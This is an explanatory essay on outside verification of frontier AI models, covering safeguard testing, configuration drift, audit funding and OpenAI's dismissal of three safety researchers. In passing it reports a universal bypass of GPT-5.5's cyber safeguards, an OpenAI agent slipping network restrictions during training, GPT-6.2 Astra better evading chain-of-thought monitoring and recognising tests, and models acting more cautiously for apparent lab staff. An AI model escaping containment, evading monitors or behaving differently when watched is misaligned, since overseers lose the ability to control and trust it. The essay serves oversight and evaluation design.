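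The altered models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The argument is that the altered gpt-oss is below High because it is weaker than o3, which is itself below High. However, o3 was closer to High than this suggests. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures, so a model's result on that test might matter most in deciding whether it counted as High. METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA.

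The reviewers saw records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning method. OpenAI then took their advice into account when it ran experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. An appendix to its gpt-oss model card lists the reviewers' recommendations as either implemented or not adopted.

OpenAI had the reviewers check its method because few outsiders could train on that scale, so an independent attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a stronger team might make the model dangerous even if a weaker one had failed.

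There is an option between repeating the whole study and only reading about it. A developer could do the malicious fine-tuning itself and let the verifier test the result with private questions. Most of the expense is in the training, and testing the finished model costs far less. The verifier would still depend on the developer to have trained the model as hard as it could, but wouldn't have to take the scores on trust.

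Even a perfect review would have covered only what OpenAI could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. People who downloaded the model can apply later training methods to it, and one skilled person can publish an altered copy for thousands of novices to use. The verifier of an open-weight model should therefore assume that every class of user has access to the best modification that any likely class of user could make and share.

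Brundage and colleagues point out that developers of closed models make special versions for particular customers, and sometimes transfer a customer's version to a data centre the customer controls. Users can also build programs that link many of a model's tool calls into one long task. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do part of the harmful work inside such a program. A verdict on the standard chat product doesn't cover these versions and programs unless the verifier tested something comparable.

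### Testing safeguards against a stated attacker

When a developer claims that its safeguards are sufficient, a verifier can test the claim much as UL tests a safe. For Model M, the verifier might first define the attacker as four experienced testers with ordinary accounts, a total of 200 hours and no inside knowledge of the filters. It would then choose one version of the model and its safeguards to use throughout the test, and write a set of forbidden requests that the developer's filter team hasn't seen.

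The testers then try to get useful answers. Specialists compare the replies with those of a helpful-only version of the model, because a vague or wrong reply shouldn't count as a success. The report gives the hours the testers worked before their first success and the share of requests they eventually got answered. If they never succeed, the verifier can say that the safeguards withstood that attacker for 200 hours, which is a narrower claim than saying that the safeguards work.

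OpenAI warns that testing a model's protections with simple prompts shows only whether they withstand simple prompts, even if the model's developer says they withstand experts. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a general way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Once an expert has found a way past a model's filters, a novice can copy it in seconds. Even if a threat model includes only novices, the test should therefore allow for methods that experts have published or sold.

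The test also has to treat account bans realistically. A model's filters may need to hold only until the developer notices the attack and closes the account. If the developer exempts testers from bans, a tester may succeed after 500 attempts when a real attacker would have lost access after 20. The exemption is useful for finding weaknesses, but the verifier should report how many of the successful attacks would have triggered a ban. Bans would do much less to stop an attacker with many stolen accounts.

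Child-resistant medicine bottles are tested on a panel of adults, who must be able to open them, as well as on a panel of children. Verifiers of AI models could also add a second panel. A filter that blocked every question about biology would defeat all the attackers, but most biologists would stop using the model. In addition to the attack test, the verifier could give a hundred legitimate scientists a set of ordinary tasks and report how many the model refused.

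Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, assessments of safeguards were comparatively rare and their results depended on the testers' skill. They also found that neither companies nor evaluators usually published substantial threat models. A reader who reads that a model "withstood expert testing" therefore often can't tell what sort of attacker it withstood, or for how long.

### What deployment data would add

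Classes of user are based on assumptions about people, and records of real use can show whether those assumptions are good. For example, a developer may assume that only trained people would attempt a certain attack, then find that most of the accounts it closes for attempting it belong to beginners. Verifiers may be able to learn from three kinds of record.

| Record | What it would show | What a verifier can get |
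|---|---|---|
| The developer's misuse reports | Who tries to cause harm, and how | The cases a company chooses to publish; more only by agreement |
| Summaries of use that protect privacy | What people use the model for, and how often | Usually totals by topic, prepared by the developer |
| Public incident databases | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Everything in the database |

Summaries of use are the most relevant evidence for finding uses that nobody listed. A developer can have software sort conversations by topic, remove personal details, drop any topic with so few users that an individual could be identified, and report totals for the rest. If a summary showed that 2 percent of conversations concerned doses of veterinary drugs, a verifier would have found a use that no one had thought to test. But the rule that drops rare topics would also leave out a terrorist cell of five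 people, and such users matter most to a weapons threshold.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't see customer data, so even a verifier with unusually good access has to rely on what the company compiles. If an AI system does the compiling, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive material, the verifier could choose the questions and plant invented conversations to check whether the system finds them.

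Incident databases are open to everyone, but they don't record how much people use each product. If a database lists 40 incidents for one model and 10 for another, but the first model has ten times as many users, its rate of incidents per user is less than half the second's. Databases also depend on somebody recognising that a model was involved, which is easier when a chatbot gives bad advice than when someone secretly uses a model to help with a break-in.

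None of these records exists for a model before its release, although its predecessors' records may be a fair guide. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer never gets most of these records. The worst-case test is therefore the main evidence for open-weight models, which are also the hardest to recall.

### Harms that no threshold names

A verifier who works with classes of user doesn't need a list of users, but still starts from a list of dangers. UL's safe ratings have the same limitation. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) notes that containers built for security are different from fire-resistant ones. A gun safe's burglary rating therefore doesn't establish that its contents would survive a fire. People have known for centuries that safes face both burglars and fires, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier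 models.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. They then tested this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

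The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues define it, and those that didn't do very significant harm. The first group included incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but not general-purpose. The second included a machine learning book with made-up citations.

This is useful evidence that the four categories have no obvious gap, but it is weaker than "all of 300" suggests because the categories are very broad. "Unintended system behaviour" alone would cover nearly any accident. Excluding minor harms also involves judgment, and a kind of harm that looks minor in its first few cases could grow. Even if all 300 incidents had counted and had been a random sample of future ones, the 3/n shortcut would still allow up to 1 percent of future incidents to fall outside the list. Future incidents will also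 probably differ from past ones, since the models will be more capable.

Capability thresholds cover much less than the four categories do. According to Brundage and colleagues, large developers' policies fully include only information security and partly include the other three. California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out emergent social phenomena. Encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves would fit one of the four categories, but a verifier checking whether a model had reached High in biology or Critical in cybersecurity would have no reason to look for that behavior.

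Brundage and colleagues also deliberately leave out structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, or a society that can't function through a power cut. They designed their list for harm that an auditor can link directly to a company's action or failure to act, though they don't oppose auditing for structural risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

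#### Can open-ended testing fill the gap?

Defenders of outside verification can reply that verifiers needn't limit themselves to the listed uses. OpenAI says its independent evaluators do open-ended work, using their own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability. It also uses expert probing, in which specialists test the model on tasks they choose, as the panel of biologists did with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Expert probing differs from red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards.

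Experts who probe a model can find dangers that a fixed set of questions would miss, such as an unexpected route around a difficult step. But their probing is usually limited to certain subjects. In this case the developer chose biologists, who were likely to find biological dangers but could not be expected to notice that the same model could manipulate an electricity market.

A larger panel of experts is more likely to find a harm that nobody listed in advance. Suppose each expert has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular harm. A panel of 30 people working independently would find it about 45 percent of the time, and it would take about 150 people to raise the chance to 95 percent. A panel with varied backgrounds would do better than one whose members all trained in the same field and think of the same scenarios.

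Brundage and colleagues would add reviews triggered by events, such as a serious incident or a new release. The outside review at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face is an example. Incident reviews work well for harms that are visible and small enough to survive, as the hoverboard fires were, but a slow harm such as the loss of skills may never produce an event to trigger one.

Together, probing and event-triggered review make the list of dangers easier to correct, which seems a good reason to do both, but they can't support a claim that a model has no dangerous capabilities. A verifier should name the fields it searched and the backgrounds of the people who searched them, so that readers can see if nobody examined a field they care about, such as electricity markets.

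The verifier must also be free to investigate unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope of their work as issues emerge. Publication rights matter too. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the output of unreleased models is confidential, and an assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. An assessor who found a danger that no threshold names would therefore have had to ask OpenAI for permission to tell anyone else.

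## Whether the verdict still covers the model in use

A developer can change a model after a verifier has tested it, often without changing its name, so a verdict that was correct for the tested version can be wrong for the one people use. UL's factory inspectors check chargers for such changes, but an AI company's customers can't inspect its model to do the same.

Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes to the system around a model that make an audit's results outdated or incomplete. A developer may relax a filter, add a tool or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation) without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some changes affect only certain users or certain times of day. Portfolio blindness means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one,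 such as a preview for business partners or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product.

How much a change matters depends on the claim.

| What is new | "Below the threshold" | "At the threshold" | "The safeguards are sufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | Retest | Probably still true, but unproven | Retest |
| A system prompt or filter | Still true, if the verifier tested without them | Still true | Retest |
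| A tool | Retest | Still true | Retest |
| A better harness, built after release | May now be false | Still true | May now be false |
| An internal or customer version | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A verdict that a model has reached a threshold lasts longest, because later inventions don't change what the model has already done. A verdict that it is below the threshold can become false even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose Model M fails at a network attack in March, and in June a hobbyist publishes a harness that lets it succeed. The March report is still an accurate account of the test, but anyone who relies on it after the harness is published will underestimate the model.

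### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The simplest check is to compare the model in use with a record of the version tested. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. The verifier prints the code in its report, along with the settings and tools it used. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the code and compare. Customers of a closed model never receive the file, so they have to trust the developer's word that they are using the model in the record.

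A verifier can check a closed model from outside by comparing its pattern of answers, which Brundage and colleagues call a statistical signature, with that of the tested version. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the verifier has to compare how often each answer comes up. If the tested version answers a certain question "yes" 60 percent of the time and an altered version does so 50 percent of the time, the verifier needs about 390 answers from each for an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A hundred separate comparisons at that risk would produce about five false alarms even if nothing had changed, so the verifier should combine them into one test. If the developer also reveals the probabilities behind each answer, a few queries may be enough to detect a change.

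A signature can miss a change that affects only the answers to questions outside the test, such as those about pathogens. A dishonest developer could also recognise the verifier's account and give it the old version, so the verifier should send the questions from ordinary accounts. Harmless changes, such as moving the model to different chips, can alter the answers slightly, so a mismatch is a good reason to ask the developer what happened but doesn't prove deceit.

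The helpful-only version and the public product also won't have the same signature, so the verifier needs records showing that the developer made both from the same checkpoint. The verifier should record the public version's signature at the time of the test.

Even with the same weights, a model may behave differently for different users. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to detect.

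Cryptographic records would reduce the need to trust the developer. In a tamper-evident log, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, and the verifier can compare that statement with the version record while the chip is serving customers.

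| Method | What it can show | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | Which file and settings the verifier tested | Usable now |
| Statistical signature | The public model answers like the tested one | Early to mid-2026, with investment and agreed methods |
| Cryptographic records of training and computing | The developer's account of its training runs is complete and unaltered | Possibly early 2027 |
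| Hardware attestation | The chips are running the tested version | Possibly late 2027 |

The readiness dates for the last three methods come from Brundage and colleagues, who made the 2027 dates conditional on large investments starting soon. In a small trial of a related technology, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and AISI on evaluations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep each side's secrets from the other. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial service.

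Matching can't reveal a version the developer never mentioned. To find one, a verifier would have to account for the developer's computing power and look for use that the declared models don't explain. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically hard, and that at the lower assurance levels verifiers will probably have to rely on what the developer tells them.

### Expiry dates, assumptions and triggers

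Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a verdict is valid only while its assumptions hold. The certificate names the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the verifier flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. A simpler option is to give the certificate an expiry date.

Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest thoroughly reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture and incident procedures, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as filters and the behaviour of the public product.

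There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every adjustment to a filter cancelled the verdict, the verdict might last less than a week. But if the verifier compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a retest is required when the share of forbidden requests that get through rises by two percentage points. Ten successive changes of one point each would raise the share by ten points without triggering a retest. The verifier should therefore compare every new version with the one it originally tested.

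An assumption behind a verdict can also fail briefly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an OpenAI agent in a training exercise got past the company's network restrictions on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Any verdict that assumed training runs had no internet access would have lapsed when the agent sent its first question. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking, which a verifier could have tested before reinstating the verdict.

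A trigger works only if the verifier hears about the event. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosing an incident, but if staff disagree about publishing it, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. Verifiers would be better off with a contractual right to immediate notice, similar to the one UL has for hazards.

Continuous monitoring has limits too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, says that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

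A validity statement for the invented Model M, to go with a verdict that it is below a threshold for network attack, might read:

> This verdict covers the helpful-only and public versions of Model M identified in the annex, with the tools listed there. It does not cover versions for particular customers or for the developer's own staff. It expires on 12 March 2027. It lapses earlier if the developer changes the weights, adds a tool or releases the weights for download, or if anyone shows that Model M can complete the attack. The developer must tell us about planned changes before making them and about security incidents within 72 hours. We will announce any lapse on our website. Each week, we use ordinary accounts to compare the public version with its signature from the day of the test. After this verdict expires or lapses, readers should treat the question as open.

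The statement leaves out changes to the filters because the verdict concerns what the model can do without them. A verdict on the model's safeguards would have to list every filter setting. The verdict has an expiry date because outsiders can build better harnesses without telling the developer or the verifier.

### Testing at the pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months, according to Brundage and colleagues. If an audit takes three months, the lead will typically change once or twice before the verifier publishes.

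The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. A model that loses the lead may stay on sale for a long time, and its users still benefit from an accurate verdict. The lead also passes between companies, so a model can remain its company's best for longer than seven weeks. But OpenAI's recent pace isn't much slower. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, about three months after designating GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Apollo's four-month embedded assessment is longer than that gap.

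Developers control how much time a verifier gets before a release. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Developers can also slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. That is enough time for a short AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 requires months.

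Capability grows during an audit as well. Estimates by AISI and Anthropic in 2026 put the doubling time of the length of task that models can complete at about four months. If a threshold corresponds to tasks of length T and the best current model has a time horizon of h, the trend reaches the threshold in about

4 × log₂(T/h) months

Suppose T is 40 hours and the horizon h is 10 hours. That leaves two doublings, or eight months. If the audit takes three months, the verdict has five months left when it comes out. If h were 20 hours, it would have one month left.

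This is a rough guide to when a company's next models will need testing, and a single release can jump ahead of the trend. The measurement is also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of METR's interval was five and a half times its estimate, a difference equal to about ten months of growth at this rate.

Developers' schedules for updating their own reports look slow by comparison. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether its reports on its models need updating, and must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. In six months, the length of task that models can complete would grow nearly threefold. The triggers for earlier revision therefore matter more than the six-month limit, and OpenAI itself has to notice when they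 occur.

### Carrying a verdict over to a successor

A verdict on one version of a model can quickly go out of date. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which says GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A verdict that GPT-6 Astra was below that threshold would have been wrong if applied to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, doesn't meet the threshold, so a verdict on either 6.2 model wouldn't cover the other.

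Safeguards don't reliably carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), so it adjusted what they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. A verifier who had confirmed in September that GPT-6 Astra's protections were sufficient would have had to test them again for GPT-6.2 Astra.

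Carrying over a verdict that a model has reached a threshold is more reasonable, since successors are usually more capable. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, as it did GPT-6 Astra. The assumption can fail, and thezvi notes that scores on the biological tests for the High level fell slightly. But a developer that wrongly keeps the label only raises a false alarm.

A quick way to check a new model is to rerun the old tests on it, and OpenAI has a version of this method. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For work by agents, another model imitates the original tools' responses. A verifier could use this method to find out with little effort where a successor behaves differently, then concentrate its full tests there.

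The shortcut gets less reliable with each generation. OpenAI says a model may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In a recent study by OpenAI, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use, which suggests that the old tests can still rank models even when their estimates of how often a failure will occur are wrong.

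### Models in use before release

A check at launch misses everything a model does before then. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would not have had a launch check. Research can also use far larger setups than customers normally do. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A verdict based on a single agent with a customer's budget would be weak evidence of what 10,000 agents can do together.

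OpenAI's procedures, as it described them in November, divide a model's life into three stages and require a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the summary by 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Use | Main protections | Outside check in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | None mentioned |
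| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring | None mentioned |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation of misuse | Third-party tests of the most capable models |

When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily it can monitor the model. It then monitors all internal use of frontier models. But the Safety Advisory Group, which may examine the decision, consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

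The embedded assessments partly fill this gap, since OpenAI says the first ones concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". But they are pilots, and the published terms do not make a model's move to the next stage depend on the assessments' findings.

Early checks matter because OpenAI's rules require safeguards for Critical models during development, even if the company never plans to release them. A verifier who arrives at launch can confirm that the safeguards exist by then, but must rely on records to determine whether they were in place when the rules first required them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also ...", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

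OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation could give verifiers something to examine sooner. Ideally it would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them.

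A developer could fairly object that a three-week audit of every checkpoint would halt research, and that its own employees are less likely than strangers to misuse a model. The verifier could instead audit the review procedure once or twice a year and test a few randomly chosen internal models, without telling the developer in advance which ones. This would require a complete list of internal models, which only the developer can currently supply.

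## Who pays the verifier, what the law requires and what follows from a finding

Developers generally choose their verifiers and decide what those verifiers may see. If developers also pay them, a verifier that reports bad news risks losing its next contract. This conflict of interest can distort verdicts even when every verifier is honest.

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of three verifiers independently has a 20 percent chance of missing this. A developer that hires one at random gets a wrong verdict 20 percent of the time. If it first asks all three for an informal opinion and hires one who thinks the model is below the threshold whenever there is one, that rises to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

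### Credit ratings before 2008, and Enron

Credit rating agencies worked under these conditions before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to grade them, with AAA as the safest grade. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

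Payment was only part of the problem, because the credit rating agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An honest agency using the same models would still have made serious mistakes, but it would have had less reason to ignore its own analysts' doubts. Verifiers of AI models also use uncertain methods, which leave room to interpret results in the developer's favour.

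The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm's clients had already left.

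Andersen as a firm had good reason to stay honest, because its reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, but the partners who handled the Enron account had much more to lose from a quarrel with Enron than their colleagues did. An AI verifier is likely to depend more on each client than Andersen did, because a specialist in frontier models may have only four or five clients, while a large accounting firm has thousands.

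### How verifiers are funded now

METR refuses fees and is funded mainly by donations. In its account of the Hugging Face inquiry, METR says that it took no payment from OpenAI, "per our standard policy". OpenAI therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can still deny METR access next time.

OpenAI compensates some of its outside assessors. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, it gives them money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to how favourable the results are. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor could still want to please OpenAI in order to be hired again.

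Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, which makes them independent of developers but not of politicians who want their country's AI companies to do well. Donors fund much of the rest of the field. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments that governments and the public want.

Verifiers and developers can have other financial ties. An assessor who used to work at an AI company may still hold its shares, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to offend it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, but was turned down. The refusal is a good sign, but auditors rarely get such offers from companies they examine.

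Specialists in this small field also change employers often. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report. A rule that barred anyone with ties to a developer from verifying its models would exclude many of the people who know how to do it.

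### Separate funds, levies and assigned verifiers

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. $10 million would pay for about five trials like the one in which Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory.

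One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the first money for a fund to pay assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to switch companies after a set period. Rotation makes it harder for an assessor to grow dependent on a client, but each new team needs time to learn the developer's systems, and the field has only a few dozen organisations to rotate.

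Members can leave a voluntary fund when a verifier it pays produces an unwelcome report. A legal levy would be harder to escape, and a regulator could both collect the money and assign the verifier.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Developer | The developer can hire a lenient verifier or drop a strict one |
| Unpaid review | Developer decides whom to admit | Donors | Donations may dry up, and the developer can withdraw access |
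| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers may leave or try to influence the fund |
| Levy with assignment | Regulator | Developers, by law | It needs legislation and a regulator that can judge competence |

Some of the best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

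The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's capabilities. Still, the experiment suggests that the conflict of interest comes from the contract and that a different contract can reduce it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Verifiers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

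Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal account, traces the case to a September 1 article on the news site The Information. The article reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to an outside researcher to disappear.

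Balesni says the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract for the Hugging Face inquiry, so if Balesni is right, OpenAI suspected a member of the team that had just investigated it. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything, and METR has since hired him as an employee.

The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for companies to keep their models' reasoning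 readable, and that he removed company secrets from it first.

Wang says she was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement that refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the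 dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, since it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers can't prove they didn't leak. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this mainly reflects the company's reputation.

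Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers used the letter to urge OpenAI not to make their dismissal a "pretext" for abandoning its plans for outside auditors. OpenAI hasn't abandoned those plans. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it announced new assessments by METR and three others.

The effect on the remaining staff may last longer. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, verifiers will learn less from interviews, whichever account of the dismissals is true. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because employees who know which subjects and channels are allowed are less likely to reveal a secret by accident.

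*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight.

### Licences for private verifiers

Several proposals would have the government license verifiers instead of doing all the testing itself. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, described a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, the regulators would compete to achieve them, and companies would have to buy the services of one. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence.

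The nonprofit Fathom promotes a related scheme of independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government can't keep pace with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to assess their own models. Fathom therefore wants one party to build the model, another to test it and a third to set the standard. It also wants verifiers to test the models with their own tools, and compares this to crash-testing a car instead of checking the maker's paperwork.

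Fathom proposes making verification compulsory where the harm could be catastrophic, as with cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. For ordinary harm to people and property, verification would be voluntary. Developers who opted in would get a mark that customers trust, easier access to insurance, and more certainty about their legal liability. Virginia ordered a formal study of this approach in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

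The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its licensing scheme would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications. An Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licence and could revoke it, for example if the verifier's methods became obsolete.

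Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, although developers still select and hire them.

### Will competing verifiers sell speed and leniency?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks this kind of market is bound to fail. An IVO that demands more than the legal minimum will take up more of its clients' time and money, so they will go to one that demands only the minimum. He points out that the credit rating agencies also had government approval, which didn't help because the penalties for bad ratings were small and came years after the profits.

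The threat of lost business doesn't reassure him either. Andersen's clients did leave, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they feared having too few left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

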